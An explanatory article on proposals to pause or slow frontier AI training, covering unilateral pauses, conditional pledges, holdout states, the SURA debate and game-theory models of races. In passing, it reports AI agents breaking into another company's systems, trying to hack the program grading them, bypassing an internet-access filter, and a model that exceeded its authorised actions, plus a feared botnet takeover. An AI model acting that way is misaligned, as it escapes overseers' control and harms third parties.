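# Unilateral AI pauses, reciprocal pause pledges and holdout states

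## What are unilateral pauses, conditional pledges and holdouts?

A pause on frontier AI is a halt to training models more capable than today's, for a set time or until some condition is met. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. Scientists and public figures have called for such a halt since 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked only for a slower pace. A company or country that stops alone may fall behind those that continue, so most of the argument is about who else would have to stop and what happens if an important company or country refuses.

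### Frontier training runs and who can carry them out

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities from training. In the first stage, pretraining, a company feeds the model an enormous dataset and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and later stages build on the abilities it produces. Every stage takes compute, which can mean either the specialised chips or the calculations they perform.

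Compute can also be used to set the limit for a pause. Nobody can tell in advance exactly how capable a model will be, but a company knows roughly how much compute it plans to use. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers treat total compute as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover training runs above some threshold. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute, so a fixed limit would allow better models as methods improved. Companies behind the leaders can also adopt efficiency gains that the leaders have already proven, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

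Few organisations can carry out a frontier training run. The American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. In the September 2026 newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have a clear lead over the rest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind.

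### Why nobody wants to stop first

Suppose five companies all believe that developing AI more slowly would be safer. A company that stops alone bears all the business losses, as customers switch to better models, researchers leave and investors lose patience. Everyone shares the gain in safety, which may be small because the other four companies are still training. So each company waits, and all five continue at a pace none of them would choose. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

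In 2023, the Future of Life Institute suspected that AI laboratories wanted to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. It argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said that AI was moving too fast. A Times of India article, *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026), noted that all three were still building it. The White House science adviser had meanwhile told the laboratories that they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous. But a company that followed this advice would be stopping alone, so it would still face the same competitive pressure.

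Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* offers the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent for competition wearing down caution, because Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the aircraft's limitations. The comparison is loose, since Boeing concealed a known weakness and nobody had asked the industry to halt, but it does show a firm that compromised safety under commercial pressure and did itself great harm.

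The five-company story also assumes that whoever keeps going ends up better off. The Future of Life Institute denied this in 2023, arguing that nobody wins by developing systems that may be uncontrollable. A company whose leaders fully believed that would have reason to stop even if its rivals continued. Most leaders seem to believe instead that the danger is serious but that they are more likely than their rivals to handle it well. Given that belief, it makes sense to wait for their rivals to stop.

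### The terms

*Pacing* means slowing the rate at which frontier models improve without halting training. For example, Amodei has proposed a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days in which a company could not use a markedly more capable new model to help build the next one, according to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. The company would keep training during that period, but with less help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said that pacing does not mean stopping.

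Holding back a finished model differs from both pausing and pacing. Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. ChinaTalk likewise says that a delayed release allows time for safety tests but does not slow capability growth inside the laboratory.

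A *unilateral pause* is a pause by one company or state that does not depend on what others do. A small example is Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, without requiring rivals to do anything in return. It did so to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security around its weights. The halt is partial, since smaller research runs continue, and Amodei has said that he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January. Writers describe the decision differently. StanislavKrym's headline says pretraining was "paused", whereas Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed" it. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

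A *conditional pledge* is a public promise to pause if named others, or enough others, also pause. For example, a chief executive might announce that her company will halt its next pretraining run on the day two named rivals halt theirs. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These were not conditional pledges, because Anthropic's commitment stood whether or not anyone matched it, and both companies promised to allow inspection, not to stop anything.

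The *participation threshold* is the number of parties, or the share of computing power they hold, at which a pledge or treaty takes effect. For example, a treaty might bind its members only once states with nine-tenths of the world's AI chips have ratified it. Until then, a state can sign without slowing down, so it need not fear stopping alone. But if the threshold is high, a single state with enough chips can block the treaty by refusing to ratify it.

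A *holdout* is a state or company that could affect the outcome and openly stays outside an agreement. If the United States and its allies agreed to pause while China declined and openly continued training, China would be the holdout. If the roles were reversed, it would be the United States. A country with no large data centres and no part in making chips could openly refuse without being a holdout in this sense, because its refusal would not affect the outcome.

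A holdout can take the risks of AI seriously and still object to who sets the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan because a few powerful laboratories in one country would agree on the standards and speed limits for everybody, according to the Associated Press story *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* in the Los Angeles Times. Cohere has no agreement to stay out of yet and may be too small to decide the outcome, but a government could refuse a treaty for the same reason.

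A cheat, by contrast, joins the agreement and trains in secret. The remedies are inspectors, chip monitoring and whistleblower protection, which all help to detect cheating. Amodei was referring to this problem when he acknowledged, as noted in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, that it would be hard to verify that authoritarian states were keeping their commitments. With a holdout there is nothing to detect. The other parties have to persuade it, pressure it, or work out whether they can safely pause without it, and even perfect monitoring would settle none of that. The two problems are linked, because a state that expects others to cheat has a good reason to hold out.

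### Researchers, companies and states

People speak of pausing at three levels, and they often carry an argument from one to another without checking that it survives the trip.

Individual researchers can refuse to do the work, but a resignation does not stop a training run. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and his former employer OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and his warning helped set off the public debate that followed. Scientists acting together have achieved more. In the 1970s biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA over possible hazards, and at the Asilomar conference of 1975 leading scientists and government experts ruled out certain experiments and wrote rules for the rest. The Future of Life Institute cited Asilomar as proof that a field can stop itself. Homeland Security Newswire doubts that the example applies to AI, because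 commercial rivals rarely show the restraint that scientific rivals may. The biologists also largely ran their own laboratories and could stop their own experiments, while a researcher at an AI company does not decide whether the next training run goes ahead.

Companies do decide whether to pause, but they face a legal obstacle that individuals and states don't. If competitors agree among themselves to slow down, a court may treat the agreement as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, and Amodei has suggested waivers from antitrust law. A government can avoid this problem by passing a law that stops every company under its authority at once, so that none of them loses ground to a domestic rival. Such a law can solve the race between companies inside one country, but not the race between countries, because no authority stands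 above Washington and Beijing to stop both.

The most common objection to a pause, that rivals will take the lead, also applies differently to companies and countries. It is clearly strong for one American company whose competitors are a few months behind, and Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that it is weaker for the United States as a whole. Chinese developers benefit considerably from following closely, partly because they can train their models on the outputs of American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that without that help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. A slower leader leaves its followers less to copy, so a national slowdown might shrink the lead by less than the length of the slowdown. This is one analyst's estimate, with caveats, but it is enough to show that the argument about a single company doesn't automatically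 apply to a country.

Reassurances about one kind of pause also don't automatically apply to another. The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2023 that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The same claim would be wrong about a single company with rivals close behind. Even with a six-month pause by the whole United States at the end of 2026, Chinese developers would nearly or fully catch up if the gap really is six or seven months and they could keep up their speed with nobody ahead of them.

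A person can accept a pause at one level and oppose it at another, as Amodei does. He postponed a pretraining run at his company without waiting for anyone else, but he opposes a general halt because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### The calls to pause, 2023 to 2026

The first prominent call for a pause came on 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend that time writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", so its participation threshold was every key actor. The letter offered no mechanism for reaching that threshold except a government moratorium if the laboratories did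 not act quickly.

The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023 and has since passed 31,000. The Future of Life Institute's list of the most prominent signatories includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Musk, and three research scientists at DeepMind. It does not include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, who could have halted the largest training runs. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government imposed the moratorium. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* describes the episode as useful for understanding the gap between calls for safety and industry practice.

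On 22 October 2025 the institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The proposed prohibition depended on conditions rather than a six-month limit, and it applied to a technology that did not yet exist rather than the next generation of models. In the same release Russell denied that the proposal was a ban "or even a moratorium in the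 usual sense", describing it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

The coalition was wider than in 2023, ranging from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement's own site lists 71,390 signatures, while the Future of Life Institute's page of open letters lists 134,015. Either figure is a measure of public concern, but the one-sentence statement does not specify who would impose the prohibition or what its supporters should do about a country that ignored it.

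In 2026 the heads of AI laboratories began to support slower development. Over the summer OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Coxon then resigned, and on 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Alberto recounts that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese reaction was hostile.

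The second essay and the six-week delay followed on 30 November, and Lotz (2026) covered both that day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which companies could raise as safety methods improve. They did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's, at least in UA.News's account of the statement. OpenAI wanted the whole industry to agree on common safety rules, because otherwise the more careful companies would lose to rivals who disregard the risks.

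## Does a unilateral pause only hand the lead to rivals?

People who oppose stopping alone usually say that it would only hand the lead to somebody worse. Four things have to be true for that to follow:

- Rivals keep training while the pauser stands still.
- They are close enough to take the lead before the pause ends.
- It is worse for them to lead than for the pauser to carry on.
- The pause gains nothing that makes up for the loss.

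The answer to each of these questions can differ for a company and a state. In November 2026 the questions came up together in a public argument over SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, coined the term in his essay *Against SURA* for a position he rejects. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. According to Alexander, SURA's supporters believe that companies worried about alignment must stop, worried employees should quit, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, regardless of whether anyone else continues. He adds that they have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

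### Would rivals continue?

A company that pauses alone should expect its rivals to carry on, as OpenAI apparently did when Anthropic postponed its pretraining run in November. Companies do watch each other, though. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's access for outside evaluators is one case of a rival following. But letting evaluators in sets a company back much less than stopping a training run, so a company shouldn't count on rivals to match a pause.

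The strategy also has a drawback, as Amodei admits. It works best for the leading company, and being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals then copy the racing along with the safety practices. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still get others to improve their safety practices.

Employees might be able to restrain rivals where executives can't. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Alexander imagines OpenAI's managers ordering researchers to build a kind of model that is harder to monitor, because otherwise Anthropic will build it first. Organised staff at OpenAI could then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their own company tried to build one. Alexander thinks antitrust law restricts deals between unions less than deals between companies. He also thinks companies would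 listen to a dozen top researchers who threatened to leave, since almost nobody could replace them. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees, but it is still looking into how to do more.

People often assume that a rival state would continue if another paused. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters, in which American analysts insist that China will continue its research if the United States slows down alone. The solution in the scenario is a joint regulatory regime with China. The analysts may be right, but they are fictional, so their confidence is not evidence of what Beijing would do.

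### Could they take the lead?

The gap between the leading companies is very small. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and trailed it by three points on a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis. If either company stopped all frontier training for six months while the other continued, it would very probably fall behind.

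A country has more room to pause. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises an earlier essay by Alexander that put the American advantage in compute at about tenfold. Alexander thought export controls mattered far more than safety rules, because they could swing the advantage between thirtyfold and less than twofold. But he was defending rules that add one or two per cent to the cost of training, and his reasoning only partly applies to a pause. Ten times as many chips will keep a country ahead if it trains slightly less efficiently, but not if it stops training altogether. They could help it regain the lead afterwards, since it could start larger runs than its rival as soon as the pause ended.

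That recovery might fail if the rival had used the time to start recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. If those gains compound, a lead of a few months could matter more than a large stock of chips.

A rival can also catch up without then pulling ahead. In the same earlier essay, Alexander described China's strategy as following fast and concentrating on applications, and a follower may slow down once it has nobody to copy. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially when judged by whether China would go on to push the frontier much further. So the United States might lose its lead during a national pause without China gaining a long one, although it is uncertain how long China would take to catch up.

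### Would it be worse if they led?

Amodei's concern about authoritarian states may be a reason for the United States to stay ahead of China, but it gives Anthropic no reason to stay ahead of OpenAI. A company that fears being overtaken by a domestic competitor has to believe instead that the competitor is less careful. That may be true, but the company has an interest in believing it.

How much it matters who leads also depends on the danger one fears most. It matters a great deal if the main danger is that people will use AI to dominate others, but much less if it is that nobody can control a superintelligent system. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) fears an AI that takes control of the world in pursuit of "alien nonhuman purposes". Such a takeover would be just as bad if the AI came from Anthropic,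 or from the United States, as if it came from a rival.

Even then, a careful leader might be safer than a careless one, and that difference has to be weighed against whatever a pause achieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful company has a 30 per cent chance of losing control of its most advanced model and the careless one has a 40 per cent chance. Handing over the lead then adds ten points of risk. If the careful company spends its pause on alignment research that cuts its rival's risk to 25 per cent, the world is safer even though the rival has won, but if the research only cuts that risk to 35 per cent, the pause has made things worse. This only works if the company publishes its results and the rival uses them. Amodei expects companies to adopt each other's published safety methods as part of the Race to the Top, so it would be hard for him to argue that research during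 a pause would benefit Anthropic alone.

### What could a pause gain?

Amodei argues that extra time would be more useful now than in 2023. He thinks slowing down made little sense then because nobody could have done much with the delay. In his view, the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now regards current models as an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even one or two more years to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability.

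He was describing a coordinated slowdown, in which nobody loses a commercial advantage. A company that stops alone buys the world less time, because its rivals keep moving towards the same dangerous capabilities. How much time it buys depends on how much those rivals rely on its work. Followers that copy the leader slow down when it does, but if two companies are level and each does its own research, a pause by one may hardly delay the other.

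Some of the gains from a pause don't depend on what rivals do. The company can study the models it already has, improve its security and move researchers to alignment, while still selling its existing products. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that a pausing company redirect its capability researchers to alignment and product work rather than dismiss them, so that it would still have income and staff if it later resumed training.

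### The argument over SURA

Alexander supports a pause if it is joint. According to Mowshowitz, he sorts strategies into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, everything else. He considers Plan A the best outcome but an unlikely one, so he expects a large share of the good futures to come through Plan C. Plan C requires the leading companies to care about alignment. If they stop and their most worried employees resign, companies that care less will take the lead. Alexander therefore wants people to campaign for Plan A while keeping Plan C possible. He thinks SURA ruins Plan C in the hope of achieving Plan A, and that it also makes Plan A less likely.

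In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes Plan C. Under this plan, the companies that care about alignment would race now and widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would agree on a pause among themselves and turn all their efforts to making one AI safe. They would release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

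So even Plan C ends in a pause without everyone taking part. A lead over less careful companies makes the world safer only if the leading company eventually uses it to slow down, and Alexander and his critics disagree partly about when to do that. Waiting would let researchers work on the very models they need to make safe, but they may not recognise when to slow down. Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He argues that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough and that the driver has to stop. Amodei's remark about bacteria once supported waiting for better models to study, but it supports waiting much less now that he thinks such models exist.

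Buterin also objects on moral grounds. He finds Plan C practically the same as the position of technologists who openly want America to win and dominate. Both camps argue that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good side, so they must accelerate. Buterin takes his standard from Alexander's older essays, which argued for methods that favour people who are in the right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing also works equally well for anyone, so if every company and country that trusts its own intentions follows Plan C, the result is the race they all say they fear.

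Alexander answered that this misdescribes his priorities. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes a passage from his reply in which his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts Buterin's point that those companies might fail to arrange one. This answers the charge that he wants the race, but Buterin's golden-rule objection mostly still applies, since a Chinese company could rank its preferences the same way and race for the same reason. Alexander also offered analogies to backing the lesser of two evils. Pace, who finds his position deeply distasteful, thinks there are better ones.

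Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well not happen, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone who cared about alignment carried it out in full. But the practical question is whether one more resignation or one more call to stop does harm, since nobody is choosing between full SURA and none. Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions of SURA to do good on balance, even for Plan C, although he isn't sure. He thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but sees no need for every individual or group to do so.

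Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only under some combination of four assumptions: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help raise awareness. Mowshowitz replies that the list isn't complete, so SURA could be a good idea even if all four were false. He is very uncertain about the prospects for alignment. Recent events support him on resignations, since Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic helped set off the public debate in September, though it is unclear whether that debate will stop a training run.

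Häggström takes the most uncompromising position. He considers it an obvious moral principle that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. Alexander's reasoning suggests the reply that this principle requires a company to stop only if stopping delays the catastrophe, and the two sides disagree about whether it would. If a careless rival would build the dangerous system by the same date, the company's withdrawal delays nothing. Someone who believes that helping to build such a system is wrong in itself will still want the company to withdraw. But someone who judges by results needs to know what rivals would do before applying Häggström's principle.

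Irving argues that Alexander chose too easy a target. In the version of a unilateral pause that Irving defends, the company stops, says that it would like others to join, and resumes training if they do not follow. It can halt only its frontier training runs or all capabilities research, and it can define the halt around its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Most of Alexander's objections are weak against this version, since the company would lose only the time it spent waiting. But if rivals know that the company will resume when nobody follows, they can keep training and wait for it to do so.

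Alexander's preferred alternative, a conditional pledge, looks less risky because the company gives up nothing until its rivals pause. Irving denies that companies would find it easier to adopt than a unilateral pause. A company that promises to stop when its rivals stop has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether they have, while considering what each will do next. Companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses alone only has to decide about its own work.

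### Amodei between racing and stopping

In September Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI models were speeding up AI development by helping build other models. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

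His plan had three steps, each needing more participants than the last. A company can admit outside evaluators on its own. Limiting the rate of progress requires companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with help from their governments. A global arrangement requires democratic governments to deal with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, the only one that did not require it to slow down.

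By November Amodei was ready to slow down a little unilaterally, but he still rejected a pause. He cites the threat from authoritarian states, the great benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The second and third reasons have nothing to do with rivals, so they would count equally against a pause that every company and country joined.

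Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say, as Alexander requested, whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. He presumes Amodei would still say no, which would mean that fear of China is not Amodei's deciding reason for rejecting a pause. He also says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if it was wrong.

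Mowshowitz reports Amodei as saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei therefore thinks the United States can slow AI development somewhat without losing its lead, but can't halt it. He could be wrong in either direction, because the lead may be too small even for slowing down or large enough for a halt.

His new proposals include a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, and an agency that could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's own version, which Häggström quotes, lasts 14 days after the company finishes training each model that advances the frontier. The difference gives some idea of how long Anthropic thinks it can wait if its competitors don't. The six-week postponement of pretraining is longer but happens only once, while the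 14-day wait would recur with every such model.

To estimate how much time the 14-day waits would add, Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress takes place while the company waits. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than three months. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months, which falls within the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. These figures are generous, because a company could continue research with its older models during each wait, and Häggström thinks six generations may be far too many. Even so, the calculation shows how much Amodei's hopes depend on a law that binds his competitors.

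### What happened when companies held back in 2026

Anthropic used to have a firmer commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have as its models grow more capable. The policy included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In effect, Anthropic had adopted as policy the argument that a unilateral pause hands the lead to rivals. This fits awkwardly with Amodei's later promise, made without any condition about competitors, that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. In November Anthropic postponed its pretraining run even though it had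 no significant lead over OpenAI on either of the indices that Mowshowitz cites.

OpenAI has held back its own AI development more than once. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company then paused further training of its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal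 safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Competitors kept releasing models. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident at OpenAI. 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with access restricted at first. By the time of Mowshowitz's November survey, there were also Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Hydrogen and Neon, and Qwen4 Max from China.

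OpenAI was back by then with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was level with Anthropic's best model on one index and slightly behind it on the other. In early December Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called it the latest frontier model, although he thought it had become less useful in many ways and he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. A company can therefore interrupt its training more than once in two months, cancel a release and remain close to the front, which is evidence against the claim that any halt puts a company out of contention.

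OpenAI's August pause is weak evidence about longer halts because it lasted only weeks and covered only part of the company's training. The rivals' releases also do not show that they gained from OpenAI's restraint, because a model released two days after an incident was already finished or nearly finished when the incident happened. The effect of a missed training run appears later, when the model it would have produced is not released, and nobody knows how good OpenAI's November models would have been without the interruptions. Benchmarks also do not measure the loss of customers and researchers who may have moved to a competitor.

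Anthropic's delay should be easier to judge because the company announced a minimum length in advance and postponed a whole pretraining run. But the run will not begin before January, and the delay's effect on Anthropic's position will be clear only when the finished model competes with whatever OpenAI and Google have released by then.

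## Is the pause problem a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Whoever slows down alone risks defeat in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. News reports such as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) often describe the pause problem as a prisoner's dilemma because of this risk, but it is present in either game. The two games differ in what a country would do if it knew that its rival had paused. In a prisoner's dilemma it would race ahead, so a promise to pause is worth little without a penalty for breaking it. In an assurance game it would pause too, and the difficulty is being sure that the rival has paused.

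### The four payoffs

Each side, whether a company or a country, can pause or race, which makes four possible results. Game theorists use four letters for what each result is worth to one side:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side pauses** | R | S |
| **This side races** | T | P |

R is the reward for a joint pause, T the temptation to race while the rival pauses, P the punishment when both race, and S the "sucker's payoff" for pausing while the rival races. The ranking of these four payoffs determines which game the rivals are playing.

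| Game | Order | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | Pause | Race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Pause |
| Pausing always best | R > T and S > P | Pause | Pause |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race, although both would be better off if neither did. An assurance game has two stable results, a joint pause and a joint race, because in either one neither side gains by changing its choice alone. It is also called a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the rabbit.

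In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The game would fit AI if a race between two countries were so dangerous that either would rather lose than race a rival that wouldn't stop. Each country would then try to convince the other that it would never stop, and proof that its rival had paused would be a reason to speed up.

The last row fits people who would pause even if no one else did, such as Häggström. They would rather stay out of a race than join it, even if the rival wins (S > P). They may think that a second racer adds to the danger, or that taking part is wrong in itself.

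In another game, called deadlock, both sides prefer a joint race to a joint pause. When Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included everyone, he is in effect asking whether Amodei prefers a joint pause to a joint race. If Amodei doesn't, no amount of trust between companies would produce a pause.

Researchers don't always use payoffs to determine which game describes an AI race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models behave in strategic situations, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. A pause could fit either game, so classifying it requires examining its payoffs.

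### How sure does each side have to be?

Suppose that a country in an assurance game thinks its rival will pause with probability p. If the country pauses, it can expect pR + (1 − p)S. If it races, it can expect pT + (1 − p)P. Pausing is better when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S),

which rearranges to

p > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

The country loses P − S by pausing when its rival races, and gains R − T by pausing when its rival pauses. With R = 10, T = 7, P = 2 and S = 0, the required confidence is 2/(2 + 3), or 40 per cent. If being left behind is worse, so that S = −5, the required confidence rises to 7/(7 + 3), or 70 per cent. The country still wants a joint pause as much as before, but it needs much better evidence that the rival will take part.

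In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited does them little harm, exploiting others gains them little, mutual cooperation is valuable, mutual conflict is very harmful, and each expects the other to cooperate. In the formula, the first four conditions mean a higher S, a lower T, a higher R and a lower P, and each reduces the required confidence. The fifth raises p itself. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, none of these changes helps until R exceeds T.

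### How beliefs about risk change the game

The payoffs depend heavily on how dangerous each side thinks AI is. Suppose that winning the race safely is worth W, a catastrophe costs K, and racing alone brings catastrophe with probability r. Then

T = (1 − r)W − rK = W − r(W + K).

A joint pause is better than racing alone when R is greater than T, which happens when

r > (W − R) / (W + K).

Let W = 100 and R = 60. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (K = 100), the risk must exceed 40/200, or 20 per cent, for a joint pause to be better. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad (K = 1000), a risk above 40/1100, or 3.6 per cent, is enough. Two governments could therefore agree that the risk is 10 per cent and still be playing different games because they disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be.

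In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher makes the same calculation but sets the value of a joint pause at zero. A joint pause then beats racing alone once the risk of catastrophe passes W/(W + K), where W is the value of winning and K is the harm from catastrophe. That threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

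The post answers Hunter Ash's argument that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its rival holds back for fear of retaliation. But if superintelligence is as powerful as its critics fear, Ash argues, building it and using it are the same act, and the loser cannot retaliate. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". That figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. Ash is right that the loser could not retaliate, but a country can also hold back because its own AI might destroy it, whatever its rival does afterwards.

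The post also shows that the point at which one game becomes the other does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. But how bad losing is does affect how confident a country in an assurance game must be that its rival will pause. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, that two racers have equal chances, and that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. With these payoffs, the formula for p gives a required confidence of 90 per cent when the risk of catastrophe is 11 per cent, and 44 per cent when the risk is 20 per cent. If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, the confidence required at 20 per cent risk rises to about 55 per cent. So a country that has only just begun to prefer a joint pause would need to be almost certain that its rival would pause too, and Ash's fear of a secret project remains a serious objection at that point.

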